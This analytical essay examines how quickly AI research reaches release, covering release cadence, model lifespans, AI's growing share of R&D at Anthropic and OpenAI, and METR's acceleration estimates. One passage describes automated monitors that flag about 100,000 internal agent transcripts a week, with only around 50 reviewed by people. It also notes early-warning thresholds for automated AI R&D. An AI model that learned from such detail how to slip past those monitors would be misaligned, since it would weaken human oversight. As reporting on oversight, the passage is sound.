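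Internal dates would solve much of this, but companies rarely publish them for techniques. Anthropic's dates for Mythos Preview, for example, start with a working model, and the research behind it could be a few months or many years old.

### Driverless cars and medical AI

Driverless cars were demonstrated convincingly long before they carried paying passengers. Brooks first attended a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987. In 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course in a race organized by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Waymo, which grew out of Google's driverless-car project, began charging passengers in the Phoenix area in December 2018, usually with a safety driver. It opened fully driverless rides to the public there in October 2020. Paid rides therefore began 13 years after the DARPA race and fully driverless public rides 15 years after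 it, both more than 30 years after the Munich car.

By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. That month, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure. The cars still had problems with freeway driving almost 40 years after Brooks heard about the Munich car.

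Robot map-making was similarly slow to mature. In March 1985, two groups independently published a way for a robot to correct its map when it recognizes a place it has already visited. Brooks, who wrote one of the two papers, estimates in *Deployment at scale takes decades* that the idea took about 30 years to become practical, partly because it needed cheap graphics chips.

In medicine, a developer may have to prove that a system works before selling it. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorized IDx-DR, which detects eye disease caused by diabetes without a doctor interpreting the image. The authorization followed a trial with 900 patients, and the company behind the system had started in 2010.

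Other medical AI reached patients with much less outside testing. Epic, a medical-records software company, supplied hundreds of US hospitals with a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model against hospital stays in Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019 and found that it had missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Their results came out in June 2021, 20 months after the last of those stays, so public feedback was slow even though the route to deployment had been short.

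### Does high-stakes use keep feedback slow?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think cases like these will remain common. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate progress in AI methods from the slower work of building applications and getting people to adopt them. A system can do well on tests and still be too unreliable for practical use, and developers discover many of its faults only when people use it for real work. If those faults could injure someone, developers and regulators will limit its use until it has a good record, so experience with it accumulates slowly. On this view, the need for real-world experience limits how fast AI systems can improve, even with better algorithms.

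Fatal crashes are so rare that it takes a great deal of driving to show whether driverless cars are as safe as human drivers. US roads have a little more than one death for every 100 million miles driven. If the rate were exactly one, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no more dangerous, because a fleet with the human rate would have about a 5% chance of driving that far without one (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). Waymo's safety analysis had covered just over 270 million miles by June 2026, seven and a half years after the company began charging passengers. Less serious accidents are more common, so a difference in their rate can be detected sooner. Over the same distance, Waymo found 82% fewer injury crashes than it would expect from comparable human drivers.

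The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that developers can learn much of what they need in safer settings. Waymo can test its software in simulation, and a hospital can run a model silently alongside its doctors before anyone acts on its warnings. Millions of people also use general-purpose language models for everyday writing and programming, and any resulting improvement is available to a doctor who uses the same model.

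The number of those users also counts against the longest estimates of the time technology takes to spread. Brooks estimates that software takes 20 years or more to reach mass adoption, and gives the Unix operating system as an example. But the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that people had adopted AI faster than the personal computer, with at least 700 million using leading systems every week. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such comparisons count everyone who uses AI, however little they rely on it.

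Their disagreement with their critics therefore depends on how much a system can learn about dangerous work from safe work. Language models may learn a great deal this way, since reading a medical record takes many of the same abilities as reading any other document. But the Michigan results are a reason not to assume so, because even a model built specifically for hospitals performed poorly when outsiders checked it in a real one. With WaveNet, by contrast, Google could put the new voice into wide use straight away and correct its mistakes later, because a mispronounced word in the Assistant would hurt nobody.

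## Release records: how often new models ship and how soon they are replaced

Developers rarely publish the date of an invention, but they always announce new models. Their release dates show that Anthropic and OpenAI now release a major model about every one to two months, compared with every three or four months in 2024. Many published figures make the change look much larger, usually because they combine several companies' releases or count minor versions.

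### Nikkei's 44 days

In September 2026 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei examined how often nine leading AI developers updated their high-performance models. Five of the companies were American, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and four were Chinese, including Alibaba and Moonshot AI. The average interval between updates since April was 44 days, a third of the earlier figure, according to Sina's *中美AI模型开发周期缩短至1/3，平均44天* (2026). That implies an earlier average of about 132 days.

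The result depends on the definition of "high-performance", which Sina's summary leaves out. For example, the research group Epoch AI dates Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to April 20 and its programming model, Kimi K2.7 Code, to June 12. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, according to the Daiwa Institute of Research (2026). The average interval between these dates is 44 days, or 87 days if the programming model is excluded.

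The short period could also bias the average downward. The figure came out on September 21, 173 days after April 1. A company that still released a model every 132 days would have only a 31% chance of releasing two in that time ((173 − 132) ÷ 132). With only one release, it would have no complete interval, so an average of complete intervals would leave it out. This probably explains only part of the drop, because other counts also show Anthropic and OpenAI speeding up.

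### Why the trackers disagree

Most counts combine releases from the whole industry instead of timing each company separately. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts 67 flagship models that seven developers released between March 14, 2023 and July 16, 2026. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), compiled by software from public trackers, covers 223 releases by ten developers since 2018. The table gives the average number of days from one release to the next, counting all developers in the group together.

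| Count | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segreto, seven developers | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| Keenable, ten developers | 17.4 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 3.9 |

The figures for 2023 differ because Segreto counted eight releases that year and Keenable counted 21. Segreto left out Mistral, which accounts for 32 of Keenable's 223 releases. Segreto also counted only flagship models, treated models launched together as one release, and began with GPT-4 in March. The two counts agree much more closely on the trend, since in both the 2026 interval is between a fifth and a quarter of the 2023 interval.

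Releases appear more frequent when a count includes more kinds of models. LM Market Cap's *Model Release Velocity*, a tracker that includes small models, lists 59 releases in September 2026, or about two a day. Nikkei published its 44-day average in the same month. Both figures can be right, since Nikkei's describes a typical leading company and the tracker's covers many developers together.

### The pooling effect

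If *n* developers each release a model every *T* days, the group releases one every *T/n* days on average. Seven developers that each take 105 days together release a model every 15 days. If seven more join at the same pace, the combined interval halves to 7.5 days, although no developer has sped up. Nikkei's nine companies, at 44 days each, would together release a model about every five days.

When developers move at different speeds, their rates add up:

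1/(combined interval) = 1/T₁ + 1/T₂ + … + 1/Tₙ

A developer that takes 30 days and another that takes 60 have a combined interval of 20 days, since 1/30 + 1/60 = 1/20.

Segreto warns that this makes the industry-wide figures "largely a composition effect", but the same analysis shows that Anthropic and OpenAI did speed up. Anthropic's average interval between releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35 days over the same periods.

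By these figures, Anthropic and OpenAI account for about half of the increase in releases between 2024 and 2026. The interval between releases for all seven developers fell from 29 days to 8, which means releases rose from about 13 a year to about 46. Anthropic and OpenAI together went from about 7 a year to 23, adding 16 of the 33 extra releases. The rest came from the other five developers, through some mixture of new entrants and faster work.

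### Which developers have sped up

In June 2026 the management professor Ethan Mollick suggested that if AI can help improve AI, even slightly, the companies that benefit should release products faster. He thought this was happening at Anthropic and OpenAI but nowhere else. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) tested the idea by counting major releases from five developers since the start of 2023.

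| Developer | Releases since 2023 | Annual rate, mid-2026 | Equivalent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 | 6 | 61 days |
| OpenAI | 11 | 5 | 73 days |
| Google | 8 | 4 | 91 days |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 2 | 183 days |
| Meta | 7 | 0 | None |

Anthropic's annual release rate had roughly tripled and OpenAI's had more than doubled. SwiftAlerts judged that the other three were not accelerating. The finding for Anthropic and OpenAI is fairly secure, because Segreto used a looser definition and found intervals about half as long but the same trend.

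The findings for the other companies are much weaker. SwiftAlerts and Segreto both report that Meta had released no leading model since April 2025. But Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 8, 2026, with a score just below that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Counting it would raise Meta's annual rate from zero to one. The two analyses disagree about Google. SwiftAlerts describes a sprint in the second quarter of 2026, while Segreto found that Google's average interval between releases grew longer that year. When a company makes only a few major releases a year, including or leaving out one model can reverse the trend.

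Even the secure finding doesn't confirm Mollick's explanation. SwiftAlerts acknowledges that more money, better management or a decision to ship more often would produce the same pattern. Segreto attributes part of the change to companies that stopped saving improvements for an annual flagship and began releasing them in smaller updates. A company can make that switch only once, so it can't halve the interval again the same way.

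### What counts as a new model

Epoch AI lists ten dates on which Anthropic made new Claude models generally available, from Opus 4 on May 22, 2025 to Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three reasonable ways of counting these releases give very different intervals between them.

| Counting rule | Release dates | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any new Claude model | 10 | 43 days |
| Only the top line (Opus, then Fable) | 7 | 64 days |
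| Only a new whole number (4, then 5) | 2 | 383 days |

The strictest rule probably misses real progress, since Opus 4.8 scored 15 points higher than Opus 4 on Epoch AI's index. The loosest rule includes Haiku 4.5, which scored lower than Opus 4.1, a model Anthropic had released ten weeks earlier. The middle rule comes closest to showing how often a customer who wants Anthropic's best model gets a new one.

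Small variants inflate a count even more. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro on March 5, 2026, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini and nano on March 17. A tracker can record these releases as one version, two release dates or four models. Updates to existing models also complicate the count. Epoch AI lists versions of GPT-4o from November 2024, January 2025 and March 2025, although OpenAI first released the model in May 2024.

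Chinese developers often announce a model before they publish its weights, the trained numbers that let other people run it. The Daiwa Institute of Research dates the release of Kimi K3's weights to July 27, 11 days after the announcement. Alibaba announced Qwen3.8-Max on August 3 and released an open version on August 12. A tracker that records both events as releases counts each model twice and adds a very short interval between releases for each one.

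A count of model names can also leave out a release. DeepSeek put out a new version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on July 31, 2026, under the same name as a model from April.

Four large American developers released models in the first week of September 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Tuesday, Meta and Google followed with Muse Spark 1.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on Wednesday, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on Thursday. ifeng's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, quotes Noah Faro of the AI finance company Farsight, who considered most of these "point" releases. Such releases upgrade an existing model instead of building a new one from scratch. Astra was the exception, and OpenAI described it as the product of years of research.

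Ahmed Abbasi, a professor at the University of Notre Dame, thought the companies were responding to one another, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, partly attributed the timing to the end of the summer holidays. If companies time their launches to match a rival's, some intervals between releases reflect marketing more than engineering.

### How long a model stays on top

Counting only models that beat every earlier one leaves out many minor releases. Epoch AI ranks models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on February 29, 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 new leaders up to June 2026, and the median time in the lead for these models was about seven weeks.

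Leads have become shorter even if we exclude GPT-4's, which may have been unusual. Between June 2024 and March 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 led in turn for 84, 96 and 98 days. The longest completed lead since then is GPT-5's, at 61 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* points out that GPT-4's long lead partly reflects how far ahead of its rivals it was at launch.

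Some new models take the lead by margins too small to mean much. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5.5 Pro, released on April 23, 2026, scores 161.29 and Claude Fable 5 scores 161.00. If Fable 5 had scored 0.3 points more, it would have ended GPT-5.5 Pro's lead after 47 days, even though each score's uncertainty range is more than ten points wide. Epoch AI expects that several leads would be moderately longer if only statistically significant changes counted.

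The pooling effect applies here too, since a leader with ten serious rivals is likely to lose the lead sooner than one with three. A short lead doesn't necessarily mean that a competitor has caught up, because a company can also displace its own model, as OpenAI did when o1 overtook o1-mini.

Other rankings give similar figures. The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) puts the average time in first place at 41 days. On LMArena, where the public votes for the better of two answers, it is about 35 days, according to Aigazine. Most former leaders stayed in LMArena's top five for up to five months and in its top ten for about seven, so losing first place doesn't make a model obsolete.

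New leaders have not kept arriving faster, however. Keenable also measured the average interval between the latest five models to take the lead on a different index. That interval fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026, while the total number of releases kept growing. These intervals don't measure how much better each new leader was, so we can't tell from them whether capability has grown faster.

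### How soon customers switch

How long a model keeps its customers can differ from how long it stays in first place. Vercel, a software hosting company, can observe customers switching because it runs a gateway that passes other companies' requests to hundreds of AI models. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reported that in November 2026, Vercel's data showed a half-life of six weeks for models, with most traffic going to models less than two months old.

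If a model's traffic halves every six weeks, about 8% remains after five months. Tunguz's customer retention figures are broadly compatible with that. After five months, AI models keep between a high single-digit percentage and about 40% of their customers, while ordinary software companies keep roughly 90%.

Vercel's customers are likely to switch models faster than most users because they build applications and agents, and a gateway makes it easy to try another model. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, high-volume workloads on the gateway use more than 30 different models on average. A hospital that has spent a year testing one model would probably switch more slowly, and someone who uses whichever model ChatGPT provides doesn't choose when to switch.

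A model's share of traffic can also fall without anyone leaving it. Within two weeks, Kimi K3 was processing nearly two-thirds of the text that Vercel customers sent to Kimi models, and its share later reached 82%. But the volume going to the older models fell only slightly, because most of K3's traffic was new. If customers send 100 units of work a week to an old model and then add 400 units for a new one, the old model's share drops from 100% to 20% while its workload stays the same. In a fast-growing market, a half-life based on shares would therefore exaggerate how quickly people abandon a model.

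New models aren't necessarily the most capable ones, either. Tunguz reports that 84% of the text on OpenRouter, a similar gateway, goes through models that are not state of the art. The six most popular of these deliver about 77% of the best models' performance at 2.5% of the price of Claude Fable 5. Many customers who switch are probably looking for a cheaper model that is good enough, so they can switch quickly without choosing the top-ranked models.

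### How soon researchers switch

Scientists have taken years to move on from a model, though the time is shrinking. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, followed 62 language models through more than 108,000 papers that cited them between 2019 and 2025. The papers came from databases that favor English-language, open-access work. Trišović used an AI classifier to separate papers that adopted a model from those that only mentioned it, then measured how long each model took to reach its peak year. The main equation was:

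log(time to peak) = a + b × (release year)

A negative *b* means that each year's models reach peak use sooner than the previous year's, with the time to peak shrinking by a proportion of 1 − eᵇ. Trišović estimated that it shrank by 27% a year. At that rate, if one year's models took four years to peak, the next year's would take 2.9 years and the following year's 2.1. Models' lifespans, which end when yearly use falls to about half its peak, shrank by 23% a year. Release year predicted time to peak and lifespan better than a model's size, design or openness did.

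Trišović also fitted a curve to each year's models as a group. The last column of the table is the start of the release year plus the age at peak.

| Release year | Age at peak use | Approximate date of peak |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.0 years | Start of 2023 |
| 2020 | 3.4 years | Spring 2023 |
| 2021 | 2.9 years | Late 2023 |
| 2022 | 2.0 years | Start of 2024 |
| 2023 | 1.5 years | Mid-2024 |

The last row is weak evidence. Models from 2023 have only three yearly counts, for 2023, 2024 and 2025, so 2024 is the only year in which their use could be seen to peak. A four-year climb like that of the 2019 models could not yet have appeared. Trišović excluded models whose use was still rising, and found that the trend weakened only modestly when the analysis required models to be older. That makes the trend among the earlier models more believable, but not the figure for 2023.

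One large wave of replacement could also explain much of the decline in age at peak. All five groups peaked within about 18 months of each other, soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. If researchers had abandoned every older model at the same moment, the age at peak would have fallen by four years between the 2019 and 2023 groups, because the 2023 models came out four years closer to that moment. The actual fall was 2.5 years. If one wave did cause much of the decline, models released after it might not keep losing 23% of their lifespan every year.

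## How the steps between a research result and a release were shortened

In 2020, a company that wanted to use machine learning typically had to train its own model and build the software to run it. In *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning*, Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence (2022) reviewed published accounts of such projects and found that companies had trouble at all four stages of the work: preparing data, training a model, checking that it met its requirements, and fitting it into the software that would run it. The developers of Firebird, which helps the Atlanta Fire Department choose buildings to inspect, had to combine 12 datasets and reconcile different spellings of the same address. In a survey by the software company Algorithmia, most companies took between 8 and 90 days to deploy a single model, and 18% took longer.

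A company can now often skip much of this work by renting access to a language model that a developer has already trained and tested. The developer does the work once for all its customers, so some of the time saved comes from sharing work rather than doing it faster. But developers have also become faster at turning their own research into releases.

### From a paper to a working model

Teams can now learn about new methods sooner. Researchers once waited months for a journal or conference to review and publish their results, but now they usually post a preprint, a version that anyone can read before review. The DPO paper appeared as a preprint in May 2023 but wasn't presented at a conference until December, the month Mistral launched its first DPO-trained models. Mistral's engineers would have missed that launch date if they had waited for the conference. Preprints are decades old, though,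 so they can't explain a recent change on their own.

The next step is to try the method on a capable model. Teams without one previously had to train it themselves, which few could afford. With open weights, they can download a model and go straight to post-training. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek released six smaller models alongside R1. It made them by training open models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, mostly of R1's reasoning. Meta had released the largest of these open models, Llama 3.3, 45 days earlier.

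A shared architecture makes it easier to move a method from one system to another. In 2016, Google's translation system and WaveNet used very different kinds of network, so an improvement to one could be useless to the other. Nearly all large language models now use the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, and most of them spend much of their computing time on attention. In May 2022, Tri Dao of Stanford and colleagues published FlashAttention, which computes attention faster by moving less data in and out of a chip's slower memory. It gives the same answer as standard attention apart from rounding, so developers can also use it with models they have already trained. PyTorch, a free software library that many AI developers use, included it in March 2023, which let developers get the speedup with a small change to their code.

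### From a base model to every customer

A developer no longer needs a new base model for each major release. According to The Decoder, OpenAI built o1, o3 and o4-mini, its reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering, on GPT-4o. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and two generations of reasoning models followed within a year, with an early version of o1 that September and o3 and o4-mini in April 2025.

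Checking used to depend mostly on people, such as engineers who read each other's code before adding it to a product. Software now does more of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes how the company is delegating its own development work to AI. According to Tokenfeed, one result was that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the problems that human reviewers had missed. This supports adding automated review more than it supports dropping human review, because it doesn't show how many problems people catch that the software misses.

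Automation has replaced more of the human work in monitoring the AI agents that work inside Anthropic. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and that only the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person. If people spent five minutes on each flagged transcript, Anthropic would need more than 200 full-time reviewers. Shortening safety testing can also bring a release forward, at some risk.

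The last step is getting the model to customers. When a company ran its own copy of a model, it had to install and test each new version itself. The large developers now mostly run their models on computers they own or rent, and customers use the models over the internet. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI began moving ChatGPT's users to GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from the menu. Many users complained, and within days OpenAI gave GPT-4o back to paying subscribers. Users didn't have to install anything for either change.

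### Using a model before its release

By deploying a model internally, developers can learn how it performs in real work before any customer has it. Staff can report faults to colleagues who can still change the model. In an ordinary launch, developers first learn from use after the release and can only apply those lessons in an update.

Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it in April 2026, so the system card could describe where the model had helped with the company's research and where it hadn't. Anthropic judged that the speedup in its progress from AI was "well short" of a factor of two, and that the gains were "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". The passage appears in Kwa (2026), a note by a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

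Internal deployment also lets a company use a new model to help develop its successors. Kwa compares the amount of code each Anthropic contributor merged into the company's shared code with the 2021–24 average. It was 2.5 times that average in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, and 8 times in the second. Kwa associates the rise to 5.8 times with Mythos Preview, but staff had that model for only the last 36 days of the quarter. If output had stayed at 2.5 times the 2021–24 level until then, it would have had to average almost 11 times that level for those 36 days, well above the next quarter's 8 times, so something else had probably raised output before staff got the model.

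Staff are also unusual users because they write a lot of code and know how to get good results from a model. They may not run into the faults that would trouble a nurse or a schoolteacher, so internal deployment can shorten the feedback delay far more for programming tools than for products aimed at the general public.

### How much of the research AI does

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published estimates of how much AI contributes to their research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers the tasks its researchers give to coding agents, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, estimates how much research Claude leads.

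| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: tasks of two to four hours that agents finished unaided | 23% in March | 46% in October |
| OpenAI: tasks of four to eight hours that agents finished unaided | 13% in March | 35% in October |
| OpenAI: success at monitoring training runs | | 79% |
| OpenAI: success at writing code that serves models to users | | 25% |
| Anthropic: research and development led by Claude | Under 1% in February | 26% in August |
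| Anthropic: code written by Claude | | Over 90% |

The hours in OpenAI's figures are estimates of how long a person would need, not how long the agent took. OpenAI explained its approach in an earlier post with the same main title, from September. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours.

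Researchers also choose which tasks to give to agents. The success rate will rise even without better agents if researchers learn to avoid tasks that agents fail, and it will understate any improvement if they start to delegate harder work. OpenAI found that researchers were delegating more complex tasks over time, so the second effect may be larger.

An agent with a 46% success rate saves less than 46% of a researcher's time, because someone has to check its work. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person has to start again whenever the agent fails. At 46%, the average time is 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours, a saving of 29%. At March's rate of 23%, the saving would have been 6%. Under these assumptions, doubling the success rate multiplies the time saved by almost five, because at the lower rate checking uses up most of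 the gain.

These results are also less impressive than AI's scores on standard tests might suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark projections with internal company data on the longest tasks that agents could complete 80% of the time. The projected tasks were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Real research tasks are messier than test questions and often lack a clear right answer.

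Anthropic's 26% is a share of its research and development tasks. According to IT之家, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, then sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. "Led" means that Claude did most of the work from general instructions while people supervised. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy, but it at least collaborated on more than 90%. Because Anthropic relied on its own model to grade that model's importance, a human check on a sample of the grades would make the estimate more convincing.

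The code figure is simpler because it measures the share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote. The Decoder reports over 90%, while The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives 80%. Neither figure accounts for how hard the code was to write or how long people spent planning and checking it.

Any measure of AI's share has another problem. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, pointed out that having AI changes what work a company does. If researchers write 100 programs by hand and then ask an AI for 900 more that they would never have bothered to write, AI's share of the programs is 90%, but the researchers have saved no time on the original 100.

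### From more output to a shorter project

Faster coding can shorten a project by no more than the time coding used to take. Suppose a release takes 220 days: 80 for coding, 100 for a training run, and 40 for tests and decisions. If AI makes coding eight times as fast, coding takes 10 days and the project takes 150, about a third less than before. Even if coding were instant, the project would still take 140 days.

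Kwa used a standard economic model, the Cobb–Douglas function, to estimate what the extra code means for a researcher's total output:

gain in total output = (gain in code)^β × (gain in other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If β is one half, and code rises eightfold while other work stays the same, total output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa also tried models in which code substitutes more or less easily for other work, and the result changed little. If researchers could not use extra code without more of everything else, they would have had no reason to write eight times as much.

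Research also needs computing power. To allow for that, Kwa used a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

gain in research speed = (gain in researcher output)^0.55 × (gain in computing power)^0.45

If researchers produce 2.8 times as much with the same computing power, research speeds up by a factor of 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8. So an eightfold increase in code makes research less than twice as fast. To double the speed of research this way, each researcher would have to produce about 3.5 times as much.

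The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that AI-written code is as useful, line for line, as earlier human-written code. In a METR experiment from early 2025, programmers wrote more lines for each task when they could use AI, and Kwa very roughly estimates the factor at 1.8. With that correction, Anthropic's eightfold increase falls to 4.4, and the gain in research speed falls to about 1.5. Because writing code has become so easy, people may also be producing code that barely matters. Even so, Kwa thinks researchers' output has probably more than doubled, though others at METR disagree with the analysis.

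Researchers' own estimates don't settle the matter. In March 2026, the median employee in Anthropic's survey reported a fourfold increase in output. But in METR's experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. These programmers had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff, and the tools have improved greatly since, but the result shows how far people can misjudge their own speed. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

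### An outside estimate

The best available check on Anthropic's figures is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

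METR based its public estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders can't repeat the full analysis because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

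Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see steady progress with a single jump at Mythos Preview. Adding the most recent unreleased internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast at Anthropic without that assistance. METR thought other causes had played a larger part in late 2025. This fits Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, in which the company attributed the gains it could identify to human research. AI assistance therefore probably explains more of the speedup in the second half of 2026 than of the earlier jump.

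Anthropic's estimates are close to METR's. Its public risk report in August put the speedup from AI at less than twofold, but a confidential version gave a central estimate only slightly below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The difference matters because Anthropic uses a doubling as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

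A developer can also improve its models faster by testing more ideas at once, so even a reliable doubling would not show that each research result now reaches customers in half the time. Judging by OpenAI's data, much of the new effort is of this kind. By mid-August 2026, its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labor, often with several agents running at the same time. Neither company has published its average time from a promising experiment to a released model, which would show whether results are reaching customers sooner.

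### Competition and spending

Competition gives developers a reason to release a finished model quickly. OpenAI faced little threat from rivals when it spent seven months preparing GPT-4 for release. Leads on the Epoch Capabilities Index now typically last about seven weeks, so a developer that held back a finished model for seven months could expect the lead to change about four times in that period.

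Releases can also bring in money quickly. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had risen 35% in less than two months, to over $40 billion, after a slow start to the year, and linked the jump to the July launch of GPT-5.6 (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*). Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. With more revenue, companies can buy more computing power, which helps them build their next models.

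But competition can't fully explain the speedup, because Google and Meta face the same competition as Anthropic and OpenAI do, and the evidence that Google and Meta have sped up is much weaker. Companies also sometimes hold back despite competition. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks to improve security. Competition probably shortens the wait between finishing a model and releasing it more than it speeds up the research itself.

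Spending has a more direct effect on research because it pays for experiments. Kwa estimates that computing power is tripling every year. By Greenblatt's formula, that alone would make research about 1.6 times as fast each year (3^0.45). But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Spending seems to have kept progress fast, while AI assistance accounts for more of the recent acceleration.

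### Steps that are hard to shorten

A long training run is difficult to speed up, even for a company with plenty of money. Its length depends on a simple ratio:

training time = calculations needed ÷ (number of chips × calculations per chip per day)

Doubling the number of chips could at best cut a 100-day training run to 50 days. The gain is usually smaller, because the chips have to exchange results and each round of training builds on the one before. Developers also tend to use extra chips to train a larger model. If the number of calculations doubles along with the chips, the run still takes 100 days.

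New base models can take even longer when they depend on new research. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, as the result of two years of research. A company can release other models in the meantime by repeating post-training, but that doesn't shorten the research.

Projects compete for scarce chips, which are also needed to serve customers, so delaying one model can speed up work on another. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted research on Astra after early signs that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, OpenAI's reinforcement-learning work used 59.2% less computing power on Astra-class models and 17.2% more on other models. The increase made up for about 85% of the drop. By these figures, the total fell by only about 2%, so researchers had found other uses for most of the freed chips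 almost immediately.

OpenAI expects computing power to become a tighter limit as AI removes other bottlenecks. More capable agents can propose more experiments, but each experiment still needs chips and time to run. The number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record in August 2026, though the company notes that its computing power had also grown a lot since 2025.

People also still make most of the decisions about what to work on. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote, and Globaia, summarizing METR's assessment, reports that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. This may change. According to The Next Web, Anthropic tested Claude on difficult decisions from real research sessions, and Claude's choice of next step matched the researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025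 and 64% by April 2026.

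## What theory says about the value of faster feedback

Developers have shortened several steps between research and release, so they can learn from their users sooner. Mathematicians and economists have used simplified models to study how much this helps. In these models, late feedback does little lasting harm if the right answer stays the same, but much more if the answer keeps changing. A few well-timed updates can be almost as good as constant updating, although tasks with many steps may need more updates.

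### What a delay costs

The simplest model is the bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only that option's reward. A developer with two versions of a chatbot faces this problem each time it decides which one to show a user. It can find out whether the user liked that version, but not what the same user would have thought of the other.

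The usual measure of performance is regret:

regret = total reward from always picking the best single option − total reward earned

If one version pleases 70% of users and the other pleases 60%, the gap is 0.1, so showing the worse version to 500 people gives an expected regret of 50.

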